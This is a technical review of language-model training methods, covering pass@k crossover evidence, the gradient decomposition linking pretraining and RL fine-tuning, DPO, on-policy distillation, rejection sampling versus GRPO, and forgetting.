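Lucky guesses probably don't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25. The sample is small, but the base models also caught up on programming tasks, where it is very hard to pass all the unit tests by guessing.

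Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asked whether the curves really cross or only appear to because of noise. The usual error bars are not enough to tell, because the estimates for neighboring values of k come from the same attempts. Yang tested nine public models with a method that accounts for this overlap, requiring clear evidence that the trained model led at small k and fell behind at larger k. Only one model passed, narrowly, and none passed after Yang corrected for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. The curves crossed visibly for all four, but for three of them the data were still consistent with the trained model never falling behind.

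These negative results are weak evidence that nothing was lost, because the expected losses are small and the tests often had too little data to detect them. For one model, Yang estimated the chance of detecting a loss of the expected size at 21%. The limit on response length also distorted the comparison. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit before finishing in 31% of attempts and its trained version in 12%, and the checker marked all of these attempts wrong.

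Yang then ran a cleaner test, with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model. One of them, DeepScaleR, led by 7.6 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.0 at k = 128. The other was ProRL, although its developers had argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. (*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists their work as the main opposing view.) Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

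In a controlled experiment, Yang trained several copies of one small model and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four copies trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A copy trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

So the crossover occurs in some models, but it is not a general law. Yang also found that hard problems became easier on average after training, though some became harder. The base model solved two problems from a 2024 competition equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other never. The losses came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve but on which the trained model settled on a wrong answer, usually the same one each time. Often this was the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang supplied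 the first few thousand tokens of a correct solution, the trained model mostly failed to finish it correctly.

### What the training selects and what it adds

A net loss at high k can hide gains on some problems. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems and followed the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. The gains are suggestive, but 256 failures don't prove that a model has no chance of solving a problem, since a model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

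Their second experiment is stronger. They updated the model only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed, using the fixed rewards that still give an update in that case. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. When they trained only on problems the model solved more often, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further with easier groups of problems.

Chen and colleagues explain the decline as *overtraining*. If a model succeeds once in 8 attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model already favors. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning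 Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that a single reward for correct answers mixes up separate jobs: keeping rare correct solutions, discovering new ones, and making common ones more reliable, which is mostly what ordinary RLVR does.

It is hard to tell what counts as new in a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, so Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods their model had seen. They used arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 10, with scrambled symbols in place of the digits. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result instead and asked for the starting number. A model can work forward through the operations or backward from the end, and each method suits one type of problem.

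The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a random mixture of the two, using problems with 2 to 5 operations. They then applied GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 operations, rewarding only the final answer. The forward-only model hardly improved on these longer problems, rising from 57.0% to 58.3%, while the model trained on the mixture rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. It had learned to use forward reasoning on one type of problem and backward reasoning on the other, although the examples had not taught it to do so.

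Training also improved the methods themselves. The backward-only model went from 38.9% to 96.0% on the problems that suit backward reasoning, but stayed at about 12% on the rest. The improvement required hard practice problems. When the researchers ran GRPO on problems with 2 to 5 operations instead, the mixed model reached only 60.0% on longer problems.

In these experiments, no model came up with a method that wasn't in its examples. GRPO taught a model to chain several problems together only if the examples had included some short chains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. Their training runs lasted at most 1,000 steps on a very small model, and they leave open whether longer training on harder problems would produce new methods.

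## One formula for both, and when the two updates coincide

Pretraining lowers an average loss over a corpus, and RL fine-tuning raises an average reward over the model's own answers. The same formula gives the gradient of both averages, but each method uses a different part of it.

### Two terms in the gradient

Write p(y; θ) for the probability that a training procedure draws y, and f(y, θ) for the score of y, which can be a loss or a reward. Either may depend on the parameters. The average score is

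Σ p(y; θ) f(y, θ),

and by the product rule its gradient is

Σ f(y, θ) ∇p(y; θ) + Σ p(y; θ) ∇f(y, θ).

The sum containing ∇p is the effect of the parameters on which outputs occur. Call it the *frequency term*. The sum containing ∇f, the *scoring term*, is their effect on the score of a given output. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, replace ∇p with p ∇log p, as in the derivation of REINFORCE, so that both terms become averages over sampled outputs:

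gradient of the average of f = average of (f ∇log p + ∇f).

In pretraining, y is a passage from the corpus, p is how often it occurs there, and f is its cross-entropy. The probability the model gives to the passage appears only inside f. Changing θ doesn't change the corpus, so the frequency term is zero. In RL fine-tuning, y is a response the model wrote and f is its reward. A response ending in 48 gets a reward of 1 whatever the parameters are, so the scoring term is zero.

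The penalty for drifting away from a reference model contains log p(y; θ), so it makes the score depend on θ. But the scoring term is still zero, because it is a multiple of the average of ∇log p. That average is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The split between the terms can also depend on how we write the problem. In an earlier example, a network drew a number x from a normal distribution with mean μ and had a loss of (x − 3)². If we treat x as the random output, μ belongs to the distribution, and the gradient consists entirely of the frequency term. If we instead write x = μ + σε, μ becomes part of the score, and only the scoring term contributes. Both calculations give a derivative of −4 on average. A sampled token can't be rewritten smoothly like this, so with a black-box reward on text, only the frequency term remains.

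Schulman and colleagues extend the formula to whole programs, which they represent as *stochastic computation graphs*. Each node in the graph is an input, a deterministic function of earlier nodes, or a random draw. If a route from θ to the score passes only through deterministic nodes, the ordinary chain rule applies along it. If the route meets a random draw, the derivative stops there, and the formula instead uses the gradient of the draw's log-probability multiplied by the sum of all the scores the draw influences.

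In pretraining, the text is an input, and there are no random draws between θ and the loss. In RL fine-tuning, θ affects the reward only through sampled tokens, so the grader doesn't have to be differentiable.

Schulman and colleagues also show how to get this gradient from ordinary backpropagation software. The programmer multiplies the log-probability of each draw by the scores that follow it, holds those scores constant, and differentiates the total, called the *surrogate loss*. The code for RL fine-tuning can therefore look almost the same as that for supervised fine-tuning. Both backpropagate through token log-probabilities and differ only in the multiplier.

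### Supervised learning as a policy gradient

If only the multiplier differs, supervised learning may just be reinforcement learning with a particular multiplier, which is a serious objection to treating them as different kinds of learning. Lv, Zuo and colleagues argue in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) that supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning are "instances of a single optimization process". *GFT* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning "a degenerate RL setting". In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the distribution from which the learner draws its outputs, and REINFORCE and its descendants are *policy gradient* methods.

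Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, give the derivation. Let y* be the correct output, so that the supervised step is ∇log p(y*). Now suppose the model samples its own outputs and gets a reward of 1/p(y*) for an exact match with y* and 0 for anything else. Only the match contributes to the average REINFORCE step, which is

p(y*) × 1/p(y*) × ∇log p(y*) = ∇log p(y*).

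This is the supervised step. If the reward for a match is 1 instead, the factor p(y*) does not cancel, so the average RL step is p(y*) times the supervised step.

In the three-token example, the supervised step toward "fish" was (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), in the order cat, dog, fish. The average REINFORCE step with a reward of 1 was (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), which is the supervised step multiplied by 0.1, the probability of "fish". With a reward of 1/0.1 = 10, one sample in ten gives a step of (−7, −2, +9) and the other nine give no step, so the average equals the supervised step.

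But the reward 1/p falls as the model gives "fish" a higher probability, from 10 at a probability of 0.1 to 2 at 0.5. The average reward is p × 1/p = 1 for any parameters, so its gradient is zero. In the two-term formula, the frequency term ∇log p(y*) and the scoring term −∇log p(y*) cancel. The equivalence therefore holds only if the procedure drops the scoring term, by holding the reward constant during each step and recomputing it afterward. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) likewise warns that such a rewriting matches gradients but not necessarily objectives.

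### Several functions of one probability

Davis and Recht offer a cleaner way to connect the methods. Let p be the total probability of all correct answers to a question. With rewards of 1 and 0, p is also the average reward. They show that several algorithms climb different functions of p, all of which rise whenever p rises:

- Plain REINFORCE climbs p itself.
- Rejection sampling draws a batch of answers, discards the wrong ones, and takes an average supervised step on the rest. It climbs a function close to log p, and the match improves as the batch grows.
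- GRPO, with its division by the standard deviation, climbs a function close to the arcsine of √p.

The slope of each function determines how much weight a question gets at a given success rate. (For GRPO, the table uses twice the arcsine, which fits its usual scaling.)

| Success rate p | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
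| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

When there is one correct answer, supervised learning maximizes log p, so it belongs to the same family. Davis and Recht make the link exact with a procedure that samples from the model until the target appears, then takes the supervised step on it. This recovers ordinary supervised learning, though they call the procedure "not very practical".

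They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A model flexible enough to put all its probability on correct answers would maximize all of them. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard classification losses, neither of which is always better.

The choice can still determine whether training works. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An untrained network names the right category about once in a thousand guesses, so the average REINFORCE step is about a thousandth the size of the supervised step. REINFORCE failed to make meaningful progress even with very many samples per image, while training with cross-entropy improved the network steadily.

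The paper's method, MaxRL, is rejection sampling with a baseline. With enough samples, it closely tracked cross-entropy, although it received only rewards. The number of samples limits how close the match can be. With N samples per question, basic rejection sampling gives a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which never exceeds N. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 16 samples give a weight of about 16, while the weight for log p is 1,000.

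Weighting may also be relevant to the pass@k dispute. GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this contributes to the decline in pass@k. The paper compared MaxRL with GRPO on two Qwen3 models and four mathematics benchmarks, and MaxRL had better pass@k than both the base model and the GRPO version in seven of the eight cases. These results support the suggestion but don't isolate the cause, because the two methods differ at low success rates as well as high ones.

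### The cost of finding the target

The equivalence between supervised learning and policy gradients is mathematically correct, but it concerns average steps. It leaves out how the procedure gets them.

Sampling until "fish" appears takes 10 draws on average when its probability is 0.1. If the target is instead 100 tokens long, and each token has a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it, the whole target has a probability of 0.5^100 and appears about once in 10^30 samples. At a billion samples per second, one success would take about 40 trillion years. With cross-entropy, a single run of the network on the target text is enough to compute an update that raises the logit of every correct token by 0.5 times the step size.

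Cross-entropy on a given text has no sampling variance. If we have the target, we know the reward of every possible output: 1 for the target and 0 for the rest. The exact sum over outputs then has only one nonzero term, and backpropagation can compute it directly. With a black-box reward, we don't know which terms are nonzero. *GFT* describes the supervised setting as having an extremely sparse reward and high variance, which is true of the version that samples outputs.

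The matching could go token by token, but the procedure would need the correct text from the start, because it would have to continue from that text after each token. At a probability of 0.5, each token would take two draws on average, so 100 tokens would take only 200. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* likewise notes that sampling each token from the model does not mean that the model wrote the context before it.

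Some researchers who use the equivalence acknowledge its limits. Wu and colleagues say that it "serves solely as a theoretical lens", and their method runs as ordinary supervised training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient with fixed data and an advantage of 1, then borrows PPO's limit on probability changes. The paper still classifies its method as supervised, because the method trains on a fixed dataset instead of the model's own outputs.

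Lv and colleagues, who make the stronger claim, start from a common objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for deviating from a set of demonstrations. Its gradient has one part that averages over the model's outputs and another that averages over the demonstrations. They merge these into a single advantage, equal to the reward plus a multiple of the output's probability under the demonstrations divided by its probability under the model. With one demonstration per question, this ratio is 1/p for an exact match and 0 otherwise, as before. The single formula therefore still needs both a grader and a set of correct answers. So does their practical algorithm, which switches between supervised and reinforcement updates according to how often the model's rollouts succeed.

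### Removing the hidden reward

Wu and colleagues also used this equivalence to modify supervised fine-tuning. They argue that the hidden reward of 1/p gives too much weight to tokens in the example answers to which the model assigns low probability, which makes training unstable and encourages memorization. Their fix, *Dynamic Fine-Tuning* (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. For "fish", the step becomes 0.1 × (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9), or (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), which is the average RL step with a reward of 1, computed without sampling.

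They fine-tuned several models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five benchmarks. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.9% to 18.0%, and DFT raised it to 31.6%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 11.0% with DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the Qwen model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

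These large gains are weak evidence for the explanation. The derivation treats a whole answer as one output, so it implies multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole answer. Wu and colleagues tried this, and accuracy stayed at 15.8%, about where the model had started, because the probability of a long answer is so small that the model learns almost nothing. The version that works multiplies each token's loss by that token's probability given the correct preceding text, which is not the policy gradient for whole answers. The gains may come from fitting incidental wording less closely. After DFT, the least probable tokens in the training answers were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let".

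Multiplying by p also undoes the effect of the logarithm, so training hardly raises the probability of correct tokens that start out unlikely. This is a problem when training is meant to teach the model something it doesn't know. On factual questions from Wikipedia, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in medicine. Llama 2 7B scored 31.4% before training. After training on 10,000 exam questions, it scored 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 29.2% with DFT. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which DFT concentrates on examples that already have high probability under the model, moving it steadily further from the original. Adding a penalty for this drift raised the score to 42.0%. With 100,000 questions, DFT scored 38.1% even without the penalty,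 compared with 35.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same equivalence to favor improbable answers, whereas DFT favors probable tokens. The paper objects that supervised fine-tuning gives the same weight to answers the model has mastered as to ones it can't produce. Its method treats the model's current success probability as a baseline and subtracts it from the reward of 1, so an answer with a success probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.9. The policy-gradient view suggests that the weights are adjustable, but experiments have to determine which adjustment helps.

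### When a model changes its own corpus

The corpus is independent of the parameters only within one training run. People publish text that language models write, and some of it ends up in later corpora, so a model's parameters influence the data used to train its successors.

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change what they predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a traffic forecast that recommends a route, which then jams because drivers follow the advice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use. The usual response is to retrain on the new data. Each round of retraining treats its data as fixed, so it computes no incentive to make future data easier to predict. Training that included the frequency term would also account for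 how a change in θ alters future data, and could then lower the loss by making the world easier to predict, for instance by filling the web with repetitive text.

Hardt works out what happens when language models are retrained on text from earlier models. Suppose "fish" follows "She fed the" 10% of the time in human text, but the first model gives it a probability of 0.3. If the next corpus is 90% text from that model and 10% fresh human text, "fish" will follow 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 28% of the time, and the next model will learn that probability. The error shrinks by a tenth in each round, so it falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. Without fresh human text, the error doesn't shrink. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so they leave out sampling error, which can make rare words disappear from generated text.

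The result changes if people select which outputs to publish. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that a supervised step on a model's own valid outputs equals a REINFORCE step with rewards of 1 and 0, up to a scale factor. If 2 outputs out of 8 are valid, the REINFORCE step is a quarter of the supervised step on those two. Cross-entropy on a filtered corpus can therefore act as reinforcement learning even though the training code contains no reward, because people already applied the reward when they chose what to keep. The equality is exact only when the outputs come from the current model. For text from people or older models, the matching policy gradient again needs the 1/p weight to correct for each text's probability under the current model.

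## Methods in between: who writes the output and how its score is used

Pretraining and RL fine-tuning differ in two ways at once. In pretraining, the text already exists and the training procedure differentiates its loss. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes the text and the procedure only observes its reward. These properties don't have to go together. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, similarly separates the source of the contexts on which a model trains from the source of the training signal. If we ask who writes the output and, separately, how the procedure uses its score, we get four groups of methods:

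| | Procedure differentiates the score | Procedure only observes the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing data supplies the output** | Pretraining, SFT, ordinary distillation, DPO | MeZO |
| **The model writes the output** | On-policy distillation with full probabilities, reward gradients, learned critics | REINFORCE, PPO, GRPO, rejection sampling, reinforcement pretraining |

Rejection sampling learns from a black-box reward, even though it takes supervised steps on the answers it keeps. It chooses those answers using a checker's score, which has no gradient.

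### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In the ordinary version the teacher writes the answers and the student trains on them. The student then practices only on the teacher's partial answers, so its own first mistake puts it in a context that training never covered. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student write instead:

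1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss, treating the response as fixed text.

Suppose the student has written "She fed the" and gives "cat", "dog" and "fish" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. With the most common loss, the gradient at the logits is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's, or (0.5, 0.1, −0.6). This is the same p − y gradient as in pretraining, except that y is the teacher's probabilities instead of a single correct token. Every token in the vocabulary gets a correction, whichever one the student sampled.

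Treating the response as fixed leaves out part of the gradient. The student's parameters affect the average loss both through the comparison at each position (the scoring term) and through how often the student writes each response (the frequency term). Agarwal and colleagues drop the frequency term, which makes training more stable and reduces the compute it needs. The student learns to agree with the teacher in the contexts its own responses produce, but it isn't trained to favor responses that lead to contexts where agreeing is easy.

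They tested the method on students with 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher with about 3 billion. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The method also combines easily with RL fine-tuning, because both need samples from the student.

The loss is usually a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. *Forward KL*, whose gradient is given above, averages over the teacher's distribution, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. *Reverse KL* averages over the student's distribution, so it penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

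Many implementations save memory by using only the token the student sampled. Yao, Dou and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, write this version as a policy gradient. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student samples "cat", the advantage is ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.25, and the step is −1.25 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), or (−0.38, +0.25, +0.13). This step raises "dog" twice as much as "fish", although the teacher gives "fish" seven times the probability. Averaged over all the tokens the student might sample, the step is (−0.30, +0.03, +0.28), which is the exact downhill step for reverse KL.

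On-policy distillation can therefore use either kind of feedback. It differentiates a known loss when it uses the teacher's full probabilities, and it runs REINFORCE when it uses one sampled token, which the teacher scores. *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough* (2026) analyzes the difference between the two calculations and warns that a good signal from the teacher can still produce a poor update if the estimate is based on one token.

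When a teacher grades every token in a response, much of its feedback overlaps. Yao and colleagues saved 64 responses by a 1.5-billion-parameter student to a single mathematics question, then trained on the first 128 tokens of each, the first 512, and so on up to 7,168. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 1,024 tokens. Later tokens were still useful, since training only on tokens 3,073 to 4,096 closed 54% of the gap between student and teacher on the first 1,024 tokens. In *1% of Tokens Can Be Enough*, training on a well-chosen 0.1–1% of tokens sometimes matched or beat training on all of them.

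### Rewards with a slope

Differentiating a reward is cleaner with image generators. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. Pixel values are continuous and each step is differentiable, so the noise can serve as ε in the reparameterization trick. If the scorer is also a neural network, such as one trained on people's ratings of images, backpropagation can run from the score through the image to the generator's parameters.

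The result is a *reward gradient*, a pathwise gradient in the strict sense, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score. Storing every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so developers often backpropagate through only the last few steps.

A *differentiable simulator* does the same for physical tasks. Suppose a controller chooses the speed v of a throw, the simulated ball lands v²/10 meters away, and the target is at 10 meters. At 8 meters per second the ball lands at 6.4 meters, and the squared error is 12.96. The chain rule gives a derivative of 2 × (6.4 − 10) × (2 × 8/10) ≈ −11.5, so one simulated throw is enough to show that the controller should throw harder. A real throw would give only the error, without the derivative.

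For real throws, the controller can get a slope from a *learned critic*, a second network that predicts the reward for an action. The critic trains by ordinary regression on actions already tried and their rewards, and the controller follows the critic's slope with respect to the action. Throws at 8 and 9 meters per second earned rewards of −12.96 and −3.61. A critic that fits both points predicts a reward 9.35 higher for the faster throw, so the controller throws harder.

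But this is the slope of a guess about the environment. A critic that had fitted a straight line to the two throws would keep recommending higher speeds, even past 10 meters per second, where the ball overshoots. Only new throws can correct it. (PPO's second network is also usually called a critic, but PPO does not differentiate its predictions with respect to the sampled token.)

### Why RLHF ignores the reward model's slope

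A reward model trains on a differentiable loss. For each pair of responses that a person has compared, it gives each response a score r, and the loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

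Backpropagation could compute the slope of the trained reward model's score, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally uses only the score itself. The main obstacle to using the slope is again token sampling, because backpropagation can't pass through that step to the language model.

Blending tokens, as in Nel's GRADE, lets the gradient pass from the reward model back to the language model. But the reward model was trained on people's comparisons of ordinary texts, so it never learned to score something that is 53% "cat" and 37% "dog". Following its gradient from such a blend may lead to other blends that score high but aren't close to any good text. Using only the reward model's score avoids this problem and also lets the two models use different tokenizers.

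### DPO: a differentiable loss from an RL objective

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on the same human comparisons without a separate reward model or any rollouts. It starts from an RL objective, the average reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence from a reference model. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

p(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where p_ref is the reference model's probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

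r(y) = β ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

We can't compute Z, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract their rewards. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, in the form used by Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*:

−ln σ(β ln(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − β ln(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected))).

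The language model thus also serves as the reward model. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. Backpropagation can compute the gradient directly because the loss is a smooth function of the model's probabilities and the responses are already in the dataset.

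The human label is still evaluative feedback. It shows which of two responses is better, not what the best response would have been, so a differentiable loss can carry the kind of information we would expect from a reward. The shortcut assumes that the reference formula describes the trained model, which is exactly true only at the optimum. With a limited set of comparisons, DPO and RLHF can produce different models. In *iterative DPO*, the current model writes new pairs during training, which moves the method to the second row of the table.

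### Labelled data as a source of rewards

MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimization, fine-tunes a language model on labelled examples without backpropagation:

1. Draw a random direction z, with one random number per parameter.
2. Compute the loss at θ + εz and at θ − εz, where ε is small.
3. Divide the difference by 2ε to estimate the slope along z.
4. Move θ along z if the slope is negative, or the opposite way if it is positive.

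If ε is 0.001 and the losses are 2.299 and 2.303, the slope is −2, so the parameters move along z. The loss can be the same cross-entropy as in SFT. It has a derivative, but MeZO never computes it, because backpropagation would have to store intermediate results from every layer. The table therefore classifies procedures rather than scores. (Evolution strategies use the same idea of random parameter changes, usually with rewards.)

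*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns labelled text into a reward in another way. At each position, the model reads the context from the dataset and samples 256 candidates for the next token. A candidate gets a reward of 1 if it matches the actual next token in the dataset and −0.1 if it doesn't, and a REINFORCE step then updates the model.

Ming and colleagues trained five models on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, and all five had a higher average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks than with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.2%, compared with 39.6% with SFT. They take this as strong evidence that training on the model's own samples helps.

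The improvement may instead come from giving less weight to improbable tokens, and not from the model having produced the candidates. Adding 0.1 to every reward leaves the average step unchanged, so rewards of 1 and −0.1 are equivalent on average to rewards of 1.1 and 0. The average step is therefore 1.1 × p times the supervised step, where p is the probability of the correct token. Apart from the factor of 1.1, this is Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which needs no sampling. The match is not exact, because Ming and colleagues flatten the probabilities slightly when they sample.

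In *reinforcement pretraining*, the model writes more of the output. It reads a passage from the corpus, writes some reasoning, and predicts how the passage continues. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the corpus and 0 otherwise. After "She fed the", for example, it might reason that the previous paragraph described an aquarium and then predict "fish". Cross-entropy alone couldn't teach this reasoning, because the corpus doesn't contain it.

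If the reward is instead the log-probability of the correct token after the reasoning, both terms of the general formula contribute to each update. One term is the gradient of that log-probability, computed directly as in pretraining, and the other is a score-function gradient for the reasoning that came before.

### Rejection sampling against GRPO

To find out whether the behavior of RL fine-tuning comes from who writes the output or from how its score is used, we can keep one fixed and vary the other. In both rejection sampling and GRPO, the model writes answers and a checker marks them, but only GRPO trains on the wrong ones.

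Xiong and colleagues compared them on mathematics, using four responses per problem and tuning each method separately. RAFT is rejection sampling, and RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and its limits on them. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over three benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
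| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO leads RAFT++ by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, very small margins compared with the gains from training. Iterative DPO reached 48.8% on the Qwen model, so methods that train on the model's own answers do not all perform equally well.

Wrong answers did affect the course of training. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds as its answers became less varied. GRPO's answers stayed more varied, and it eventually overtook RAFT++.

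Training on wrong answers could also do harm. With fixed rewards of +1 and −1, REINFORCE also trained on problems where every attempt had failed. Xiong and colleagues found that dropping those problems, as GRPO does automatically, improved the training reward more than any other single change they tried. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, however, raised pass@256 by training only on such problems. The two results may be compatible, because Xiong and colleagues measured average success, and pushing probability away from a model's usual answers could easily lower that while raising pass@256.

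### Forgetting and the source of the answers

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can lower its performance on old ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry and tool use as the new tasks and six unrelated benchmarks as the old ones. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new-task and old-task performance that each method reached. Performance on the old tasks hardly changed as the model learned a new task with GRPO, but it fell substantially with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

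Shenfeld and colleagues then used the chemistry questions to test two possible causes, the source of the answers and the use of wrong answers:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | The model | No | Low |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Other models | Yes | High |

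The source of the answers made the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues explain why, starting from the fact that a task often has many correct answers. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 and the odd labels 0.2 in total. It can become fully correct by raising each even label to 0.2. If the SFT data label every even digit as 0, the network must put all its probability on 0. The reverse KL divergence from the original network is 0.22 in the first case and 1.83 in the second.

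A reward for correctness allows the smaller change, and the KL divergence from the original model predicted forgetting well. In the digit experiment, a curve based on forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, and for the language models it accounted for 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34–58% in the digit experiment.

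Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients with rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the correct solution closest to the starting point. The proof relies on assumptions that neural networks generally don't satisfy. It also measures closeness by reverse KL, which predicted forgetting slightly less well (93% in the digit experiment) than forward KL.

Two further tests show that low forgetting doesn't require a score-function gradient. In the first, the researchers calculated the fully correct distribution closest to the original network's for each digit and drew SFT labels from it. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the second, a model trained by SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. Both tests used cross-entropy on labels that the network being trained hadn't written, but changed the distribution of correct answers that those labels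 represented.

### How fresh the data must be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in larger models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. SFT on correct solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by 0.5. Plain REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points on the puzzles but also caused no forgetting. In most cases, removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference.

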